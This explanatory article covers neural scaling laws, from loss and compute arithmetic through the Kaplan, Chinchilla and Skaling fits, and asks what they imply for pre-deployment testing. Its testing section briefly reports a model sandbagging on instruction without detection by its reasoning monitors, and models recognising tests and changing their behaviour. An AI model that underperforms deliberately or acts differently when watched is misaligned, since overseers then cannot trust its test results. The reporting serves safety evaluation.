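# Neural scaling laws and what they imply for pre-deployment testing

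## What is measured in training and what is tested before release

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the amount of computation used to train it. For language models, the relation is very regular. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion adjustable values and found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it.

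People who test models for safety instead want to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's network, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether its refusals hold up under pressure. Some rules for when this testing has to happen use the computation spent on training as their trigger, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using prediction error.

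### Loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. (Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.) During training, a program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens.

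The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four words these invented probabilities, each time seeing only the words before:

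| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| chocolate | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| Sum | | 11.513 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.878 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^2.878, or about 17.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity, or cross-entropy. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08 and left the other probabilities unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.705 and the perplexity to about 15. Some of the loss is irreducible, because a loss of zero would require certainty about every word, and no model can be certain how a stranger's sentence will continue. The rest is the excess loss, which scaling can reduce.

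A model's loss also determines how small a file it can compress text into. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that any model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token the model expected takes few bits to store. Greene tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on news articles published after the models were released. The model with 0.6 billion parameters used 0.80 bits per byte of text, the one with 4 billion used 0.66, and the one with 14 billion used 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip used 3.03. The models' figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the articles. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the training of better compressors as the main source of progress in AI, and most other techniques as ways to use the result. Pachocki is the OpenAI chief scientist behind the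 November proposal.

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training so that the model cannot score well by having memorised it. The result depends heavily on the kind of text. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, Greene's largest model needed 1.87 bits per byte, three times its figure for news. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *PALOMA*, built a benchmark from many kinds of text because they did not want to assume that a result on one kind carries over to the others. Kaplan and colleagues, however, had found a roughly constant gap between the loss on the training distribution and the loss on other texts, so that both improved together. Greene's numbers fit that pattern fairly well, though they cover only a handful of texts. The largest model's loss was lower than the smallest's by 0.20 bits per byte on the news and 0.24 on Joyce. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham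 (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed dataset drawn from its own codebase, so those recent figures strictly measure how well the models predict OpenAI's code.

The way a developer cuts text into tokens also changes the loss and perplexity. The model gave the chocolate sentence a probability of 1 in 100,000. If another developer's tokenizer split "chocolate" in two, and its model gave the sentence the same probability, the sum of 11.513 would be divided among five tokens. The loss would be 2.303 and the perplexity 10, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing their losses per token directly would make Anthropic's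 look better than it should. Bits per byte avoids this problem because the sentence has 23 characters and takes 16.6 bits to encode, or 0.72 bits per byte, under either tokenizer.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training tokens (D) are the tokens the model learns from. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or a multiplication). The similar abbreviation FLOPS often refers to a chip's speed in operations per second.

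A simple rule connects them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six as follows. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N should count only the parameters in use.

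Regulators do the same arithmetic. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

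A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 870 days for this. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model with only 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100 chip-hours, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model used almost nine times as much compute, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to how much compute its training used.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the loss by 0.8:

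| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.00 | | 20 | 0.602 |
| 10²¹ | 3.20 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.505 |
| 10²² | 2.56 | 0.64 | 22 | 0.408 |
| 10²³ | 2.05 | 0.51 | 23 | 0.311 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.64 | 0.41 | 24 | 0.214 |

On ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then flattens as compute grows. The curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes because, as the last two columns show, each increase of 1 in the logarithm of compute lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount, 0.097. If L = a × C^(−b), then log L = log a − b × log C, which is the equation of a line with slope −b, and here b is 0.097.

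A developer can forecast a large model's loss by training a few small models, plotting their losses, and extending the line to the size of the model it wants to build. The line also shows how much compute an improvement requires. In the invented example, halving the loss takes about 1,300 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured an even gentler slope for model size: doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided data and compute were not limiting performance. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 13 doublings.

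No such line can continue indefinitely, because a pure power law approaches zero loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but expected the trend to flatten before it reached that point. Adding a constant for the irreducible loss solves this problem, and the excess loss above that constant then follows the straight line. Evidence is needed to judge how far a given line can be trusted beyond its last measured point, since a fit to small models contains no information about anything that happens only in large ones.

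### Pretraining and post-training

All of this concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and works in many steps) lets it apply the knowledge.

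Developers usually quote loss for the base model, so the figure leaves out gains from later stages of training, which can be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The figures are uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer partway through, perhaps without correcting for it, and the held-out dataset is small. Still, anyone who used both models would notice that GPT-5.2 is much more capable, and Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the findings of an international panel of scientists, reports the same shift across the field. Pretraining has since picked up again, and Cotra, Denain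 and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Tests before release

Pre-deployment testing is done by a developer, or someone it invites, before a model is released or widely used internally. There are three kinds of test. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what the model could help someone with bad intentions do, or could do on its own, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Tests of behaviour check whether it tends to deceive its users or exceed its permissions. Tests of safeguards measure how well the protections around the model withstand attempts to bypass them.

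OpenAI ran all three on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. On capabilities, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Such a level is a capability threshold, meaning that a model that reaches it must have stronger safeguards.

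To test behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal coding work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, when testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected by the monitors that check its written reasoning. To test safeguards, OpenAI had people inside and outside the company search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. It also retested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

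Developers do most of this work themselves, so the company with the most to gain from a release also does most of the measuring. Outsiders do some of it. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's report on its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes a section on its capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator.

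Developers use the results to decide how to secure a model and who can use it. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted its stored copies and began monitoring all the model's activity inside the company. It also made a set of alignment tests a condition for internal use, and planned to let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Earlier that year, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence.

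### From compute to behaviour in use

Training compute predicts how a model will perform in use only if compute predicts loss, loss predicts performance on particular tasks, and performance on tests predicts performance in use.

Scaling laws directly support only the step from compute to loss, not the step from loss to tasks. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the usefulness people perceive in models, but stresses that it does not measure success at tasks. Pachocki, who would base a shared limit on the connection between loss and tasks, expects further transformative capabilities as loss keeps falling, but admits not knowing what they will be. Even a very accurate forecast of loss could therefore leave testers unsure what to test for.

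Test results can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, because the model may notice that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some models can distinguish testing from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during simulated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the examination linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the good results on behaviour overstate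 how well the model would behave in real use.

A rule that requires new tests whenever training compute has grown by some factor, or a law that applies above a certain number of FLOP, works only if compute is a fair guide to what a model can do after post-training. That means inferring loss from compute, and then capabilities from loss. A threshold based on loss avoids the first inference but still depends on the connection between loss and dangerous skills. Testing the finished model directly avoids both inferences, but the model may still behave differently for its users than it did for its testers.

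## How loss falls as models, data and compute grow

Evidence that error falls predictably with scale is older than today's large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured this pattern in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading network design and a large training set, and cut the set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on each portion. The work took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

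Hestness and colleagues at Baidu divide the curve of error against training data into three regions. With very little data, a network does little better than random guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this lasted until the network had about 25 training images per category. Error then falls as a power law of the amount of data over a long range. Eventually it should level off above zero, because some examples are wrongly labeled and some outcomes are inherently uncertain. The team saw this last region only in toy problems, as none of their real tasks had reached it.

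In the power-law region, error fell much more slowly than expected as data grew. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the Baidu team measured about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation and only 0.066 for predicting words. Doubling the data cuts the error by 29% with an exponent of 0.5, but by only 4.5% with an exponent of 0.066.

The network's design had almost no effect on the exponent. Two different kinds of network had nearly the same exponent for word prediction, and a better training method for character prediction lowered the whole curve by about 5% without making it steeper. The exponent seemed to depend on the task and its data, although Hestness and colleagues could not say what determined it.

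### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues extended these measurements to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and covered a far wider range of sizes. They varied the training dataset from 22 million to about 23 billion tokens, all drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well.

To isolate each quantity, they made sure that the others were not holding the model back. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and stopped when its loss on held-out text no longer improved. For compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget, and corrected for inefficiency in how much text the model processed between updates. Three formulas fitted the results:

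L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is in FLOP, converted from the unit they used. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. If the exponent is α, ten times as much of the resource multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), and halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much:

| Resource | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much on the loss | Multiple needed to halve the loss |
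|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.84 | about 9,100 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 |
| Training compute | 0.050 | × 0.89 | about 1,000,000 |

The multiple for compute is so large because a bigger model and more training both require compute. These formulas set no minimum loss above zero, so they treat the whole loss as excess loss.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss when they held the number of parameters fixed and varied the depth, the width and the number of attention heads (the components that relate each token to earlier ones). A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, fell far from the trend relating loss to parameter count. That trend was clean only when they excluded the embedding parameters,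 which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back.

Changing the type of network did affect loss. LSTMs, an older type that reads text in sequence, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones. Models with the same loss can also differ in skill. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) notes that later studies generally confirmed that shape has little effect on pretraining loss, but that one of them found depth unusually important for performance on tasks after further training.

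Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. They had concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with data growing slowly. If a developer keeps scaling this way, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7 per token, though the crossing point could easily be off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of natural language.

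### One formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula itself. They worked at DeepMind, where they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses to:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain however long the model trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens rather than unlimited text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

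With these values, the formula gives the following losses for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and for the same model with ten times as much of either or both:

| Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.162 | 0.536 | 2.388 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0.281 | 2.325 |
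| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.69 | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |

Halving the size term takes about 8 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times the tokens. Halving the whole excess loss takes both. These figures are not directly comparable with the much larger 9,100-fold increase in the previous table, because Hoffmann and colleagues subtract a floor from the loss before they measure the slope. Where the experiments overlap, the two formulas nearly agree. With unlimited data, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies the total loss by 0.83 in the Hoffmann formula and by 0.84 in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. From 1 billion to 10 billion, the Hoffmann formula gives 0.91, because the floor now makes up most of the remaining loss.

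The fitted constants are less certain than they appear. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the data points in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their findings. The size exponent hardly moved, at 0.35, but the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and the floor also differed significantly. With the new data exponent, ten times as much data cuts the data term by 57% rather than 48%. There was also a problem with the parameter counts, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three ways of counting the models' parameters and found that the constants barely changed.

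### The Skaling law

In the table above, a model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.192 whether it trains on 20 billion or 200 billion tokens. Any formula that adds a size term to a separate data term has this property. In *Skaling* (August 2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues challenged this assumption with two large grids of training runs that varied size and data separately. They used Farseer, an existing set of 404 runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and their own set of 134 runs.

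By comparing neighbouring runs in the Farseer grid, the team, based at Meta, estimated how the gain from a larger model changes as data increases. An additive formula requires no change at all. In most of the grid, however, the gain grew with the data. The formula they propose adds one number, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. When k is below 1, each resource helps more if the other is plentiful. For example, with k = 0.4, cutting the size term from 2 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.19 if the data term is 2, and by 0.27 if the data term is only 0.5 because there is more data. Kaplan and colleagues had also linked size and data through an outer exponent, but their formula had no floor and did not let the two inner exponents vary independently.

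Videau and colleagues then fitted the additive formula and their own Skaling law to part of each grid and predicted the runs they had held back. For models larger than any in the fit, the Skaling law reduced the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% on Farseer and from 0.83% to 0.39% on their own grid. For runs with more data than any in the fit, it reduced the error from 1.98% to 0.88% on Farseer and from 1.44% to 0.58% on their own grid. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but not at the corners, where a small model had trained on a lot of text or a large one on very little. A third formula with nine fitted constants did worse than the Skaling law in most of the tests, so extra flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

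The strength of the link between model size and data varies between experiments. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on both main grids. It was between 0.77 and 0.90 on Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements and on a set of runs on computer code, and in those two cases the new law predicted about as well as the old one.

The result also makes the loss floor, E, harder to estimate. On the team's own grid, the estimate fell from 1.75 under the additive formula to 1.14 under the Skaling law, and on Farseer it fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so a slowly shrinking term can replace the constant without spoiling the fit. A model on their grid with a measured loss of 2.3 would have an excess loss of 0.55 under the additive formula and 1.16 under the Skaling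 law, so the estimate of how much loss further scaling could remove depends on the choice of formula.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers have since identified several mechanisms that would produce a power law, and more than one may contribute.

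One explanation is that a larger model can represent the structure of its data in finer detail. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways and the network divides this space into K cells, with a simple approximation in each. The width of a cell shrinks as K^(−1/d). If the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the approximation error is proportional to the cell's width, the error falls as N^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many parameters. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives this result along with versions for smoother functions, which need fewer cells. This result gives an upper limit on the error for a particular kind of approximation, and deep networks may do better. Using it to predict a language model's exponent would first require independent measurements of the dimension and smoothness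 of language.

A second mechanism concerns how often features of text appear in the data. Some, such as common grammar, appear constantly, while others, such as the name of a minor river, appear once in billions of words. In Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), a model learns a feature once it has seen it, and the remaining error comes from features it has not yet seen. If the frequencies follow a power law, the error also falls as a power law as data grows. Suppose the feature of rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^(−1.1). A hundred times more data then lets the model learn about 66 times as many features, but the added features are so rare that the error falls by only about a third. The exponent is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, near Kaplan and colleagues' value for data. This agreement is little evidence for the theory, because the 1.1 was chosen to produce it. Hutter calls his model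 "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling, and he leaves open whether it can predict anything about real networks.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to skills. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or ability, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a network that has learned only the first n has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, so α is also the exponent for parameters. If a network must see some minimum number of examples to learn each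 quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α.

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents matched the theory less well. For the number of training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that, more generally, the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

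The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia family of open models and found a parameter exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest of the seven models. Under the theory, the usefulness of skills should then fall with a slope of −1.08. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to draw on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, which is compatible with the theory only because the method's error is at least 0.2. On the artificial problem, where the correct slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so each prediction would have to depend on many skills.

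The theory can also be checked against the relation it predicts between the parameter and data exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25, fairly close to their fitted 0.28, and Michaud and colleagues counted this as slight support for the theory. The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* removes that support, because its data exponent of 0.37 is larger than its parameter exponent, while the theory predicts a smaller one. Michaud and colleagues judged the published exponents "too messy" to decide the matter.

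Their original version also treats parameters and data as separate limits on what a network can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a law in which the two jointly limit the number of skills learned, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct data it is trained on. Videau and colleagues found a broadly similar dependence in their grids, but this does not show that the underlying skills are discrete.

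*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to predicting an exponent. It starts from two properties of a text. Knowing more of the preceding words makes the next one easier to predict, but the gain from further context shrinks at a rate γ. The relation between words also weakens with distance, at a rate β. With little data, a model cannot tell a weak long-distance relation from chance. The random noise in P tokens is about P^(−1/2) and the relation at distance n is about n^(−β), so the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). This limit leaves an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

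For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When small transformers were trained on different amounts of each text, their loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions over most of the range tested. The work could also explain why Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that different networks had the same slope on the same task. If a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the exponent depends only on the text.

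Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from a model already trained on a large amount of the same text, so their prediction is not made entirely in advance. Their experiments involve relations across a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The theory also covers only the exponent for data. No theory has yet predicted a leading model's exponent before its developer measured it, so developers still estimate exponents by fitting curves to smaller training runs.

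## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a model with twice the parameters can train on half as many tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget, and it can be derived from the joint loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

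### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The formula is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Once C is fixed, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens, so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term but raises the data term, because the same compute now pays for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying by N, gives:

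α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, the best split makes the size term and the data term equal. Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives the optimal size, and the optimal number of tokens follows from it:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With equal exponents, the optimal model size and amount of training text both grow as the square root of compute. If compute increases a hundredfold, each increases tenfold.

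The same algebra gives the rate at which loss falls if a developer splits every budget optimally. With the optimal N, the size term is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term is always α/β times the size term, so the whole excess loss falls at that rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put the exponent for compute at 0.178, using constants from a later refit (α = 0.348 and β = 0.366). With this exponent, ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. The exponent is about half of α or β because the extra compute is split between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute was far smaller, at 0.050, partly because their formula had no floor on the loss.

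### Chinchilla and Gopher

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models because, in their fits, model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of training data D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

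Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways from their training runs:

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Train each model size for four different lengths and find which size has the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fix nine compute budgets, vary the model size within each, and find the bottom of the loss curve | 0.49 | 0.51 |
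| Fit the joint formula to all the runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |

By all three estimates, size and data should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best model would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
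| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Chinchilla also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues gave that result less weight because Chinchilla's training text was four times as large, and so more likely to include some of the test passages. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text, so the split between model size and data does not account for the whole improvement. A smaller comparison avoided most of these differences. The team trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal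 size under Kaplan and colleagues' law, and one with 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the older result, then corrected the method step by step, using over 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

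| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning rate schedule to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they then adjusted for inefficient batch sizes.

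The last layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and up to 90% for the smallest. The warmup, an early phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which was longer than the whole optimal run for some small models. Those models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, was also too large for small models, some of which received only a few hundred updates. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the main cause was a mismatch between the learning rate schedule and the run length, but correcting it made little difference.

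Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They took the Hoffmann formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and computed the optimal split for models of the sizes used in 2020. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the published 0.73. Embeddings take up a large share of a small network and a negligible share of a large one, so excluding them makes the optimal size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues point out that this calculation explains the adjusted exponent but leaves out the effect of the warmup.

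All these mistakes matter most in small models, which are also the ones developers can train in large numbers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate, and six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable results. But they tested predictions of loss, and an error in the counting rule can do more harm to an estimate of the optimal split between model size and data.

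### How small errors in the fit change the split

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave a smaller optimal model than the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling*, the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, traced this to errors in the fit. Putting Gopher's budget into the equations above gives the following splits:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP |
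|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 153 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 93 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 16 |

The published paper rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. This matters because the exponent applies to a number of tokens in the billions or trillions. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13%, and at Gopher's budget it lowers the recommended model size by 8 billion parameters. The rest of the difference comes from a program that stopped searching for the best constants too early, as the original team confirmed. The same fault made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would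 have required about 600,000 training runs.

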